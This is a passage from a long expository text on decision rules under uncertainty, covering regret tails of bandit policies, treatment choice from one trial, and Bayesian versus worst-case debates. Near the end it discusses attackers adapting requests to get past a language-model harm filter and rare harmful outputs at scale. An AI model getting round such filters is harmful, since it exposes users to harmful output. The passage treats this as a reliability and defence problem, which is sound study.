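| Thompson sampling | 341 | 350 | 360 | 365 |
| UCB with the new bonus | 371 | 361 | 339 | 310 |

At their best settings, the policies get about the same average reward, but the new bonus needs a small κ to do so. In a simulation with two arms whose means were 0.2 and 0.8, the standard policies had a visible cluster of runs with a total reward near 100, which is what the worse arm alone would yield. This cluster was largest when κ was small. The new bonus produced almost no such runs at any κ.

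### One policy for every failure probability

Standard UCB policies can have typical-case guarantees. The designer must first choose δ, and can then set the bonus so that regret is at most of order √(KT ln(T/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. But each δ requires a different policy.

With a slightly different bonus, a single policy can satisfy a bound for every δ at once. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

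σ√(KT) × ln(T/δ) / √(ln T)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For T = 10,000, changing δ from 1% to one in 100,000 raises this bound by only half. Because it applies at every δ, it limits the whole tail rather than a single quantile.

### The trade-off curve

There are also policies between logarithmic and √T regret. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, consider policies whose expected regret grows no faster than about T^α in the worst case and T^β on each fixed instance, where α is at least 1/2 and β is between 0 and α. For a policy that knows T in advance, they show that the smallest achievable worst-case probability of regret above x is roughly

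exp(−min(x / T^(1−α), T^β))

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. For regret proportional to T, the limit is e^(−T^β). With a million pulls and α = 1/2, this gives:

| β | Expected regret on a fixed instance | Probability of regret proportional to T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | of order ln T ≈ 14 | a power of 1/T, such as 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.25 | of order 32 | e⁻³² ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.5 | of order 1,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

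In each row, the exponent of the probability is about as large as the expected regret. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove a general version of this for two arms. The probability of a very large loss in one environment is at least e^(−C × r), where r is the policy's expected regret in a similar environment in which the better arm has become the worse one, and C does not depend on T. This is because the policy has to pull an arm that seems inferior to find out whether it has misjudged that arm, and each pull can reduce the probability of a mistake only by a roughly constant factor.

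Raising α helps with losses that are large but well below T. If β = 1/2 and T is a million, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the bound on the probability of losing 100,000 from about e⁻¹⁰⁰ to e⁻³⁹⁸, but raises the bound on worst-case expected regret from about 1,000 to 4,000.

The policy that achieves this curve uses the smaller of two bonuses:

min(η₁(T/K)^α √(ln T) / n, η₂√(T^β ln T / n))

The 1/n term controls the worst-case tail, and the 1/√n term controls the tail on each fixed instance. The bonus is the smaller of the two, which is the 1/√n term for about the first T^(2α−β) pulls and the 1/n term after that.

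On a fixed instance, a policy that knows T in advance can also reduce the probability of regret above x to about e^(−T^β), while one that does not can only reach about e^(−x^β). With β = 1/2, the probability of regret above 10,000 in a million pulls is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ if the policy knows T and e⁻¹⁰⁰ if it does not. A policy that does not know T cannot do all the exploration early that a long run would justify. Successive elimination is unsuitable when T is unknown because it never returns to an arm it has dropped, so Simchi-Levi and colleagues use UCB with a bonus that grows over time.

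*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) extends these results to rewards that do not come from a parametric family such as the normal distributions. It gives the first upper bounds on the regret tail of asymptotically optimal policies in this setting, and the bounds also cover some heavy-tailed rewards.

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) studies a policy with a budget of forced exploration. Beyond that budget, the probability of regret above x is at most of order e^(−c g(x)), where the function g sets the amount of forced exploration and c is a constant. If g grows as (ln x)², this bound falls faster than any inverse power of x, while the number of forced pulls grows more slowly than any power of the horizon T.

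## Choosing a treatment policy from a single sample

A bandit policy can sometimes make up for an early mistake because it keeps choosing and receiving rewards. A health planner deciding whether to adopt a new drug may have data from only one trial, and decides once for everyone. The planner's policy is a statistical treatment rule, which maps each possible trial result to a treatment or to the share of patients who will get the new drug. Researchers usually judge such a rule by its average regret over all possible trial results, although the planner sees only one.

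### Judging a rule before or after the data

Abraham Wald developed this way of judging rules between 1939 and 1950. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (Manski and Tetenov, 2023) sets out his procedure. The planner first lists the possible states of the world, such as all the average effects that the drug might have. For each state, she works out the rule's mean loss over the samples that could occur. She discards any rule if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. She can then compare the remaining rules by their mean loss averaged over states with a prior, or by their mean loss in the worst state. In 1951, Savage proposed that she minimise the largest mean regret in any state. This minimax-regret criterion is worst-case over states and average-case over samples.

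Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, defend judging a rule in advance when the planner has to commit to it before seeing the data, as the designer of an algorithm for future data does. They note that the practice is controversial when no commitment is necessary. Bayesians object that it is unreasonable to judge a decision by what the same rule would have done with samples that never occurred. If the trial showed a clear benefit, a Bayesian would ask only what this result implies about the drug.

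The dispute makes no practical difference to a planner who has a prior and minimises expected loss. Her overall expected loss is the average of the expected losses given each possible sample, weighted by the samples' probabilities, so choosing the best action for each sample also gives the best rule in advance. The two approaches can give different answers if she has no prior or cares about something other than the mean loss.

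### The empirical success rule

Let τ be the new treatment's true average benefit over the old one, and ȳ the trial's estimate of it. Suppose we measure both in units of the estimate's standard error, and that ȳ is normally distributed with mean τ and variance 1. The empirical success rule gives everyone the new treatment if ȳ is above zero and no one the new treatment if it is below.

For a rule that treats everyone or no one, mean regret is the probability of choosing the worse treatment times the welfare lost by doing so, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains. The empirical success rule's mean regret is largest, at 0.17, when τ is about 0.75, and no rule has a lower maximum. A planner who adopts the treatment only if it passes a one-sided test at the 5% level needs ȳ above 1.645. Her mean regret can reach 0.84 because she often rejects treatments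 with moderate benefits. Medical regulators conventionally allow a 5% chance of approving an ineffective treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of missing an effective one. Manski and Tetenov call this asymmetry illogical from the standpoint of statistical decision theory.

In large trials, the expected loss from sampling error is small. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, report that with 300 patients on each of two treatments, and outcomes of success or failure, the lowest possible maximum regret is 0.0069, or about seven lost successes per 1,000 patients. The empirical success rule, which picks the treatment with the higher success rate, achieves this minimum. When the two groups differ in size, their algorithm can find rules with a lower maximum regret than empirical success.

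In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) criticise the rule for its sensitivity to chance. Suppose a patient's outcome under the new treatment is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and the old treatment is worth 0. After 100 successes and 99 failures, the rule assigns everyone to the new treatment. If one success had been a failure, it would have assigned no one to it.

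This sensitivity matters little in itself, because such an even result suggests that the true benefit is close to zero, and then either choice does little harm. The more serious problem arises when the treatment has a substantial effect but the estimate has the wrong sign. In Kitagawa and colleagues' main example, τ is 1. The estimate ȳ is positive in 84% of samples, and the rule then has no regret. In the other 16%, the rule treats no one and has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

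### Treating a fraction of the population

Kitagawa and colleagues propose to minimise mean square regret instead:

E[regret²] = (mean regret)² + variance of regret

If a rule treats a fraction a(ȳ) of the population, its mean square regret is τ² × E[(1 − a(ȳ))²] for a beneficial treatment and τ² × E[a(ȳ)²] for a harmful one. For the empirical success rule at τ = 1, the squared mean regret is 0.025 and the variance of regret is 0.134, so most of the mean square regret comes from the variance.

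Squaring regret makes hedging worthwhile. Suppose a planner treats 99% of the population whenever the empirical success rule would treat everyone, and 1% whenever it would treat no one. When the original choice was right, squared regret rises from 0 to 0.0001τ². When it was wrong, squared regret falls from τ² to 0.9801τ². Hedging therefore lowers mean square regret as long as the probability of error is above 0.5%. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that, for a common family of distributions that includes the normal, every all-or-nothing rule with a cut-off is inadmissible under mean square regret, meaning that some fractional rule does at least as well for every effect size and better for some. These cut-off rules are admissible under mean regret.

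The rule with the lowest maximum mean square regret is

a(ȳ) = e^(2.46ȳ) / (1 + e^(2.46ȳ))

The rule treats half the population at ȳ = 0, 65% at 0.25, 89% at 0.84 and 98% at 1.64. In the trial with 199 patients, it would treat 54%, or 46% if one success had been a failure.

To derive the rule, suppose that τ is either 1.23 or −1.23, with equal probability. After a result ȳ, the probability p that the treatment is beneficial is given by the formula above. The expected squared regret is then proportional to

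p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a²

which is smallest at a = p. Without the squares, the expression would be a straight line in a, with its minimum at 0 or 1, which is why mean regret leads to all-or-nothing rules. Kitagawa and colleagues show that the rule's mean square regret is no higher for any other value of τ. It follows, by the same argument as in Yao's principle, that no rule has a lower maximum. Treating a share of people equal to the probability that the treatment is better is also how Thompson sampling works, but here the planner has no further data to gain from it.

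### How the ranking depends on δ

When τ = 1, the fractional rule's regret is 1 − a(ȳ). This regret falls as ȳ rises, so its 80% quantile occurs at the 20% quantile of ȳ (0.158) and its 90% quantile at the 10% quantile of ȳ (−0.282). The regrets at these values are 0.40 and 0.67.

| Regret when τ = 1 | Empirical success | Fractional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.159 | 0.209 |
| Mean square | 0.159 | 0.113 |
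| 80% quantile (δ = 0.2) | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% quantile (δ = 0.1) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Probability of regret above 0.95 | 15.9% | 1.4% |

When τ is 1, the empirical success rule is better under a typical-case standard if δ is above 0.159 and worse if it is below. But the planner does not know τ. If she wants a bound that holds for every effect size, the fractional rule is better at both δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.1, the 90% quantile of regret can be as high as 1.28 under the empirical success rule, because the rule chooses wrongly in at least 10% of samples for every effect up to that size. Under the fractional rule, it is at most 0.67. At δ = 0.2, the bounds are 0.84 for the empirical success rule and 0.42 for the fractional rule. The empirical success rule has the smaller bound only when δ is above about 0.44, which few planners would accept.

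The fractional rule makes large losses less likely but raises the average loss. Suppose a treatment with τ = 1 adds one year of healthy life for each of 10,000 patients. The empirical success rule loses all 10,000 years in 16% of trials, so its average loss across all trials is about 1,590 years. The fractional rule loses about 2,090 years on average, but it loses more than 9,500 in only 1.4% of trials.

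The fractional rule is more attractive for one large decision than for many separate ones. Over many decisions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so the rule's higher average regret matters more. Over 100 independent decisions of this kind, the 99% quantile of total regret would be about 25 for the empirical success rule and 27 for the fractional rule.

The fractional rule also works only if the planner can divide the population. If she instead decides for everyone with a single coin toss, using a(ȳ) as the probability, regret is again 0 or 1, and it is 1 in about 21% of cases rather than 16%. Each patient's chance of getting the worse treatment is also about 21%, however she divides the population. The benefit of the fractional rule is that these errors don't affect everyone at once.

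### Quantiles of welfare

Manski and Tetenov also question the focus on means. They think one rule should rank above another if its distribution of loss is better at every quantile. When neither of two rules is better at every quantile, they see no compelling reason to compare them only by their means. One measure they suggest is a quantile of welfare across samples, where welfare is the average outcome in the population.

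If a rule treats either everyone or no one, then for a given treatment effect, its regret at failure probability δ depends only on whether its probability of choosing the worse treatment is above δ. At δ = 0.1, reducing that probability from 30% to 11% leaves this regret unchanged, while reducing it from 11% to 9% brings it to zero.

This standard is empty when δ is above one half, because a planner can ignore the trial and toss a coin. She is wrong half the time whatever the effect is, so her regret at that δ is zero in every state. For δ below one half, Manski and Tetenov prove that no all-or-nothing rule has zero regret in every state if the possible effects run continuously from harmful to beneficial and the probabilities of the data change continuously with them. Such a rule would have to adopt harmful treatments with probability below δ and beneficial ones with probability above 1 −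 δ. But as the effect moves from harmful to beneficial, the probability of adoption must pass through one half, and for effects near that point the rule is wrong almost half the time.

Zero regret is possible if there is a gap between the possible harmful and beneficial effects and the data are precise enough. For instance, if the planner knows that the effect is at least 1.5 in either direction, the empirical success rule is wrong in at most 6.7% of samples. Because this is below 10%, the rule's regret at δ = 0.1 is zero for every possible effect.

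Quantiles can also make a very cautious criterion less extreme. Suppose a planner knows how good the old treatment is and wants to maximise her lowest welfare over all states. If she measures welfare by its mean over samples, she should never adopt the new treatment, because any rule that sometimes adopts it has a mean below the old treatment's welfare in states where the new one is harmful. But if she uses the 10% quantile, she can adopt the new treatment whenever ȳ is above 1.28. She then adopts a harmful treatment in fewer than 10% of samples, so this quantile never falls below the old treatment's welfare, and it is higher when the benefit is above 2.56.

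### When a quantile makes the timing matter

Manski and Tetenov point out that a planner who has a prior and uses a quantile criterion may choose differently before and after seeing the data. In a made-up example, a trial will give result A or result B with equal probability. After B, a treatment with no loss is available. After A, the planner can choose a risky treatment, which has a loss of 10 with probability 15% and otherwise none, or a safe one, which always has a loss of 3.

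Suppose she wants to minimize the 90% quantile of loss. Before the trial, a plan to use the risky treatment after A has a 7.5% chance of a loss of 10, so its 90% quantile is zero. The safe plan has a loss of 3 half the time, so its quantile is 3, and she plans to use the risky treatment. But after she sees A, the chance of a loss of 10 rises to 15%. The risky treatment's quantile is now 10 and the safe one's is still 3, so she would want to abandon her plan.

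The Bayesian objection matters in practice here because the plan meets the 10% limit only by counting result B, which did not occur. A planner who can commit to a plan before seeing the data may accept this, as a regulator might when fixing one approval rule for many future trials, but someone who decides only after seeing A has little reason to. Mean square regret avoids the conflict because it is still an average, although of a different loss. A planner with a prior who minimises it makes the same choices before and after seeing the data, and gives extra weight to large regrets.

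### Quantiles of patients' outcomes

A planner might instead care about a quantile of individual outcomes, such as median survival or the earnings of the poorest tenth of trainees. Suppose the better treatment cures 60% of patients and the worse one 50%, and a rule picks the worse one in 5% of trials. By Manski and Tetenov's measure, the 10% quantile of welfare is 0.6, because the average outcome is 0.6 in 95% of trials. But the 10% quantile of an individual patient's outcome is zero, because at least 40% of patients are not cured whichever treatment the rule picks.

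Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, study this second kind of quantile. They combine the randomness in the sample, the choice of treatment and the patient's response, then take a quantile of the result. They consider this natural for someone choosing for one individual, such as a doctor treating a patient or a traveller picking a hotel from a few ratings.

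Minimax regret provably gives almost no guidance when the planner judges treatments by a quantile of their outcomes. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the trial either includes a fixed number of patients on each treatment or assigns patients at random. For any quantile strictly between 0% and 100%, every rule has a maximum regret of 1, so all rules are equally good by this criterion, including those that ignore the data. If the planner already knows the old treatment's quantile and tests only the new one, a rule that ignores the data is still optimal. Never adopting the new treatment is optimal if the known quantile's value is above one half, and always adopting it is optimal if the value is below one half. If the value is exactly one half, every rule is optimal.

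This happens because a quantile can jump when probabilities hardly change. Suppose the planner cares about the median, the new treatment always fails, and the old one fails 49% of the time. The old treatment's median outcome is 1. If the planner has more than a 2% chance of choosing the new treatment, the overall failure rate is above 50%, so the median falls to 0 and regret is 1. If the old treatment's failure rate were closer to 50%, a smaller chance of error would have the same effect. No finite trial reduces the chance of error to zero in every state, so for any rule there is some state in which regret is 1.

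These results do not apply to Manski and Tetenov's criterion, which averages over patients before taking a quantile over samples. They depend on allowing states in which a success rate is extremely close to one half, so they do not show that trial data are useless to someone who cares about the median. If the planner can assume that both success rates are at least 5 percentage points away from one half, the empirical success rule has no regret for the median even with ten patients on each treatment. Tossing a coin can still have a regret of 1, for example if one treatment succeeds 55% of the time and the other never does.

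## Where the probabilities come from: priors, adversaries and changing conditions

A planner with trial data knows roughly how large the sampling error is likely to be, because the trial's design determines it. In many other problems, it is less clear which probability distribution a typical-case guarantee refers to. Two people can use different distributions for the same facts, and an outcome that is atypical under one may be quite likely under the other.

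Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each black or red. A gambler bets on black ten times, putting the ball back after each draw. One observer is sure that the urn has 50 balls of each colour, so she puts the chance of losing all ten bets at one in 1,024. Another thinks that every number of black balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. He also gives black a 50% chance on the first draw, but puts the chance of ten losses at 9.5%, because the urn may have very few black balls. At δ = 0.05, only the first observer can guarantee that the gambler wins at least once.

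### Four sources of probability

Probabilities can come from a physical chance process, past data, a prior, or randomness the designer adds. If the gambler has counted 50 balls of each colour and shakes the urn before each draw, the 50% chance of black comes from a physical process she can inspect. If she has only watched 1,000 earlier draws, half of them black, her 50% estimate comes from data, and she has to assume that nobody has changed the balls since. If she has neither a known urn nor past draws, she needs a prior, and a guarantee based on it means little to someone with a different prior.

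*Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) recounts Ellsberg's observation that many people tend to prefer a bet on an urn known to be half black and half red to the same bet on an urn with unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. No single prior can justify this preference. Someone who prefers the known urn when black wins must think black has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If she also prefers the known urn when red wins, she must think the same of red, but the two chances add up to 100%.

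The gambler can also create a probability herself by tossing a fair coin to choose a colour, as the planner with two sites did. But she then wins half the time on average whatever the urn contains, so she cannot profit from an uneven one. With 90 black balls, always betting on black would win 90% of the time.

### Steinhardt's case for guarantees

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2012 that Bayesian methods are best when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough. He recommended frequentist methods when there is no good prior or the user needs guaranteed performance. By frequentist methods he meant those that use no prior over the states of the world and are designed to find a rule that does well in every state.

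One of Steinhardt's examples amounts to a choice among 100 doors, one of which hides a trap. Opening the trapped door loses 1, opening any other gains 1, and opening none gains 0. With a uniform prior, opening a door gains 0.98 on average. Someone who wants the best worst case opens none, because any particular door could be the trapped one. Steinhardt left out randomised choices for simplicity. If the person picks a door uniformly at random, her expected gain is 0.98 wherever the trap is, so this choice is best by both methods.

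Steinhardt objects to relying on a prior partly for practical reasons, since good priors for complicated models are hard to design and the calculations can be too slow. Bayesian methods can also do badly against an opponent. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player predicts each move from the previous ones and plays whatever beats the predicted move. An opponent who runs the same prediction model knows what she will play and can win every round.

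In 2014 he made a stronger case for guarantees that need no prior, using online learning as his main example. A gambler hears advice from N people before each of T horse races and wants to do nearly as well as the best adviser. If the loss in each race is between 0 and 1, a standard method keeps her expected loss per race within

√(ln N / (2T))

of the best adviser's. With a billion advisers and 1,000 races, the difference is at most 0.10. The races may be related in any way, and an opponent may even have arranged them.

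But this is a bound on regret, so it guarantees little if all the advisers are bad. Adding more advisers to be safe weakens the bound. If the advisers cover every possible sequence of yes-or-no predictions, there are 2ᵀ of them and one makes no mistakes, but the formula then allows an error rate of 59%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The gambler therefore has to choose a limited set of advisers, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior. Steinhardt answers that the gambler's assumption is explicit and fairly weak, since she needs only one good adviser. A Bayesian's optimality guarantee assumes that the data come from the prior, which is rarely true.

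Defenders of Bayesian methods also cite the complete class theorem. Under some technical conditions, for any non-Bayesian rule there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well in every state and better in some. Steinhardt replies that the theorem does not identify which prior to use. Always estimating 7, whatever the data, is a Bayesian rule for someone certain that the answer is 7, and no other rule does better if the answer is 7.

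### Is the adversary too powerful?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, objects that worst-case analysis often assumes an unrealistic adversary. His example is a method for combining yes-or-no predictions from n advisers. Each adviser starts with a weight of 1, which halves after every wrong prediction. The deterministic version follows the side with more weight, while the randomised version follows each side with probability proportional to its weight. If the best adviser makes m mistakes, the limits are:

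- Deterministic: at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes
- Randomised: at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes in expectation

With 16 advisers, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, these come to 58 and 33.

The first limit follows from the total weight. When the deterministic version makes a mistake, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, and halving that weight cuts the total by at least a quarter. After M mistakes the total is at most n(3/4)ᴹ, but it cannot be below the best adviser's weight, (1/2)ᵐ. In the worst case, just over half the weight is wrong each time the deterministic version errs. The randomised version would be right almost half the time in those rounds, so its limit is lower.

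Yudkowsky points out that this worst case needs an environment finely tuned to the algorithm's current weights. The comparison also lets the environment exploit deterministic choices but not random ones. If an adversary had a copy of the random numbers, the randomised version's limit would no longer hold. He therefore predicts that the deterministic version will do better on most real problems. For example, when 30% of the weight is on the wrong side, the deterministic version is certain to be right, while the randomised version has a 30% chance of being wrong. He adds that a smaller upper limit on mistakes does not make an algorithm better, since both versions might make eight mistakes in practice.

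This is a good objection to ranking policies by their worst-case bounds, but the bounds are still useful because they cover every sequence of data, including harmful ones that arise from a pattern nobody has noticed. Steinhardt also replied that a designer can often make the assumption about randomness true by keeping the source of randomness private. The randomised bound still does not cover the complete worst case, because, as a comment on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* notes, extreme bad luck could make the random choices wrong every time.

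Worst-case guarantees also depend on which worlds the analyst includes. If one possible world ends in disaster whatever anyone does, the criterion gives no guidance, as in the sensor problem when all three locations could fail. Steinhardt accepted this point, and he values guarantees partly because they show when a design is not good enough. If a task requires a score of 3 and the best available policy guarantees only 2, the designer has to find a better policy or another assumption she can justify.

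Yudkowsky replied more broadly that he values Bayesian probability as an explanation of why methods work, and that people may use whatever algorithms work. On that view, he and Steinhardt could agree about which policy to use and still disagree about why it succeeds.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Results on Bayesian learning usually assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. In an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy explains why this assumption cannot hold for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about. The agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them, and none of them can fully describe a world that contains it.

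Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to avoid this problem. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, defines a hypothesis as a set of environments instead of a single one. For instance, the hypothesis that every second bit in a sequence is 0 includes every process that does this, however complicated the other bits are. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set. Suppose it earns 1 point for each correct prediction, loses 1 for each wrong one, and may abstain. It will predict the bits it knows to be 0 and abstain on the rest, which guarantees 50 points from 100 bits.

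One critic questioned whether anyone should choose policies this way. In the worst case a person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans a day on that basis. The reply was that infra-Bayesianism takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, and still has a prior over hypotheses. The value of a policy π is

Σ wₕ × (lowest expected reward of π in any environment in h), summed over hypotheses h

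where wₕ is the weight of hypothesis h. Suppose that a hypothesis with weight 0.1 allows anything to happen, including an immediate stroke, so that every policy scores 0 on it. Another, with weight 0.9, says that strokes are rare, and two policies score 0.8 and 0.6 on it. Their total values are 0.72 and 0.54, so the first hypothesis has no effect on the choice. As evidence accumulates, the agent can also learn that strokes are rare.

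The critic also argued that a learner whose hypotheses leave something out does not know the true worst case either. Infra-Bayesians answer that they only need to assume the world has some simple properties the agent can exploit, whereas a Bayesian has to assume the whole world is simple enough to describe. The infra-Bayesian assumption is much weaker, but the guarantee can still fail if the true environment lies outside every set in the prior.

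Choosing by the worst case can also make the timing of a decision matter, as the quantile criterion did for the health planner. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, the agent earns 1 for naming the coin correctly and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" has an expected reward of at least 0.5 in both worlds, while naming the coin correctly has an expected reward of only 0.25 in the second. But once the coin has landed heads, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan of always saying "tails". Diffractor and Vanessa solve this by having the agent also count the reward it would have expected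 in each world if the coin had landed tails.

The agent is not assumed to have a private source of randomness. A random number generator is part of the environment and may be biased, insecure or missing.

### When an opponent picks the realisation

A typical-case guarantee gives no protection against an opponent who can choose the realisation. Even if the atypical set has probability one in a million, the opponent can pick from it every time.

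In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) use a search program as the opponent. They test three learned policies: Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data over a network; Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. The program searches for sequences of network conditions or jobs that maximize a policy's regret. Searching for high regret excludes network failures that no policy could handle.

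The best possible policy for each scenario is too hard to compute, so the benchmark for Sage and Park is the best of several conventional methods under the same conditions. The optimum is at least as good as this benchmark, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case regret. On ordinary test data, the gap was 1.7% for Sage and 0.3% for Park. In the scenarios that the search found, it was 63.8% for Sage and 43.5% for Park.

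The search does not estimate how often such scenarios occur. If Sage's network conditions resemble the ordinary test data, 1.7% is the better guide to its performance, but an operator whose network is open to attack should plan for something closer to 63.8%. Operators can limit the search to conditions they consider realistic, for example by capping the rate of data loss, but the result then does not cover conditions outside those limits.

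Much of the worst-case regret was avoidable. Hè and colleagues used the failures to derive simple rules that adjust a policy's action only in states resembling those failures. The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the gap and preserved ordinary performance, but retraining Sage on difficult scenarios lowered its performance on ordinary data.

### When conditions shift

Conditions can also change without an opponent. In the power-cut example, cuts lasted one hour on average, and a 4.6-hour battery was enough for 99% of them. If the average rises to two hours, the same battery fails in 10% of cuts. If we ignore the 12-hour cap, a 13.8-hour battery would originally have failed once in a million cuts, but would now fail once in a thousand. For exponentially distributed cuts, doubling the average length raises the failure probability from δ to √δ. The strictest guarantee therefore weakens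 by the largest factor, much as it did for bandit policies when the variance was underestimated.

If the designer can bound the size of the shift, she can adjust the guarantee. Suppose the failure probability is at most δ under the old distribution. If no event becomes more than c times as likely, the failure probability is at most cδ under the new distribution. If no event's probability rises by more than η, it is at most δ + η. With δ at one in a million and η at 1%, the second bound is just over 1%. Almost all of that comes from the possible shift, so a larger sample from the old distribution would hardly improve the bound.

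She can also choose a policy with the shift in mind. Distributionally robust methods take the worst case over a limited set U of distributions:

min over π of max over P in U of E[L(π, Φ)], with Φ drawn from P

The standard is average-case if U contains a single distribution and worst-case if U contains every distribution. In a talk on decision-making with incomplete observations, Suilen (2026) describes a version in which the probabilities of observations and of the next state can take any values in such a set.

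The set of distributions the designer allows for can determine which policy is better. In the earlier example, policy A has regret 50 on some bad realisations and 0 elsewhere, while policy B always has regret 1. If the total probability of the bad realisations is between 0.5% and 3%, A's mean regret could be as high as 1.5, so B is the robust choice. If the designer can rule out probabilities above 1.5%, A's mean regret is at most 0.75 and A is better.

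Allowing for shifts also makes the result depend on the size of rare losses. Suppose the bad set has probability 1%, and U contains every distribution that makes no event more than 20 times as likely. A's highest mean regret is then 20 × 0.01 × 50 = 10, which is also its average regret over the worst 5% of realisations. If the loss on the bad set were 500, A's highest mean regret would be 100, but its typical-case regret at δ = 0.05 would still be zero.

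### Smoothed analysis

Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced in 2001, lets an adversary choose the input but then adds a little random noise:

smoothed cost = max over x of E[cost(x + noise)]

In a made-up example, a program's input is a number between 0 and 1. The program takes a million seconds if the input falls in a hard interval of width one-millionth, and one second otherwise. An adversary can choose an input in the interval, but adding noise of up to 0.01 in either direction makes the input miss it 99.995% of the time.

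| Inputs that the bound covers | Highest mean running time |
|---|---|
| Uniformly distributed | 2 seconds |
| Any distribution that makes no set of inputs more than 10 times as likely as under the uniform | 11 seconds |
| Any input, plus uniform noise of up to ±0.01 | 51 seconds |
| Any input, without noise | 1,000,000 seconds |

The third row is also a worst case over a limited set of distributions, one centred on each input. Unlike the second, it requires the designer to know only how much noise the inputs contain, not which inputs are common. With noise of at most 0.0001, the smoothed time would be about 5,000 seconds. If the hard region were wider than the noise, adding noise would not help.

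The main application is the simplex method, which solves linear programs, the kind of problem solved to find the best affine policies. The constraints define a many-sided shape, and the method moves from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Under most of the rules researchers have analysed for choosing the next corner, the number of steps grows exponentially on some problems. In practice it is usually roughly proportional to the size of the problem. Spielman and Teng showed that with normally distributed noise in the constraints, the expected running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise relative to the scale of the data. Problems that take exponentially long must therefore be rare even among problems very similar to them.

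Smoothed analysis explains a good deal about why the simplex method works, but the theorem assumes independent noise in every coefficient. Real constraints contain many exact zeros that measurement error does not change, for instance where a depot does not serve a town. The proof also uses a rule for choosing corners that is slower than those in common use. Smoothed analysis also does not make every hard problem easy. If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, no algorithm can find an equilibrium of every two-player game in polynomial smoothed time.

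### When people respond to the policy

Sometimes the policy itself changes the distribution. Suppose a city wants a road with enough capacity for peak traffic on 99% of days, but a wider road attracts more drivers. To meet that target, the road needs capacity for 1,000 cars an hour plus half its current capacity. A road built for 1,000 cars an hour needs to carry 1,500. When the city widens it to 1,500, traffic grows and the road needs to carry 1,750. Each plan would have met the 99% target with the old traffic, but falls short once the new road opens.

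Zhu and Han (2026) study such problems in *Performative Scenario Optimization*. They write P_x for the distribution that results from decision x, and look for a decision x* that is the cheapest way to meet the requirement with probability at least 1 − ε under P_x*, the distribution x* produces. In the example, x* is a capacity of 2,000, since 1,000 + 2,000/2 = 2,000. The city can approach it by repeatedly measuring traffic and widening the road, without a model of how drivers respond.

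This procedure converges only if decisions have a weak enough effect on the data. Here each extra unit of capacity attracts half a unit of traffic, so the shortfall halves at every step. If it attracted 1.2 units, the road would always be too narrow. Zhu and Han prove convergence under a similar condition, with a number of samples that grows slowly at each step. They use the scenario approach's binomial bound at each step, which limits how often the new decision would fail under the distribution that the old decision produced, but not how often it will fail after people have responded to it.

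Their convergence proof also assumes that the scenario design approaches the cheapest design with failure probability ε as the number of samples grows. This is not true in the battery problem. A battery that covers every recorded power cut only gets larger as records accumulate, so it moves further from the 4.6-hour design.

Zhu and Han illustrate the method by simulating a filter for harmful requests to a language model, where attackers change their requests to get past it. The filter and the requests settle into a stable pattern, but the simulated attackers follow a fixed formula that limits how far they change their requests. Real attackers might discover a new method after the filter appeared to have stabilised, and the filter's failure rate could then rise well above ε.

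## Using one learned policy many times: rare failures of AI systems

A filter for a language model has to deal with an enormous number of requests, so even a stable and very low failure rate may not be low enough. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day and answers each one harmfully with probability one in a million. The model gives one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week, so a guarantee with a δ of one in a million for a single query has a δ of 63% for a day's queries. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 1%, the failure rate per use has to be about one in 100 million.

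Repeated use weakens a guarantee in this way only if each use involves a new draw. It does not increase the probability that the training sample was unrepresentative, because all the uses depend on the same sample.

### Tests without a failure

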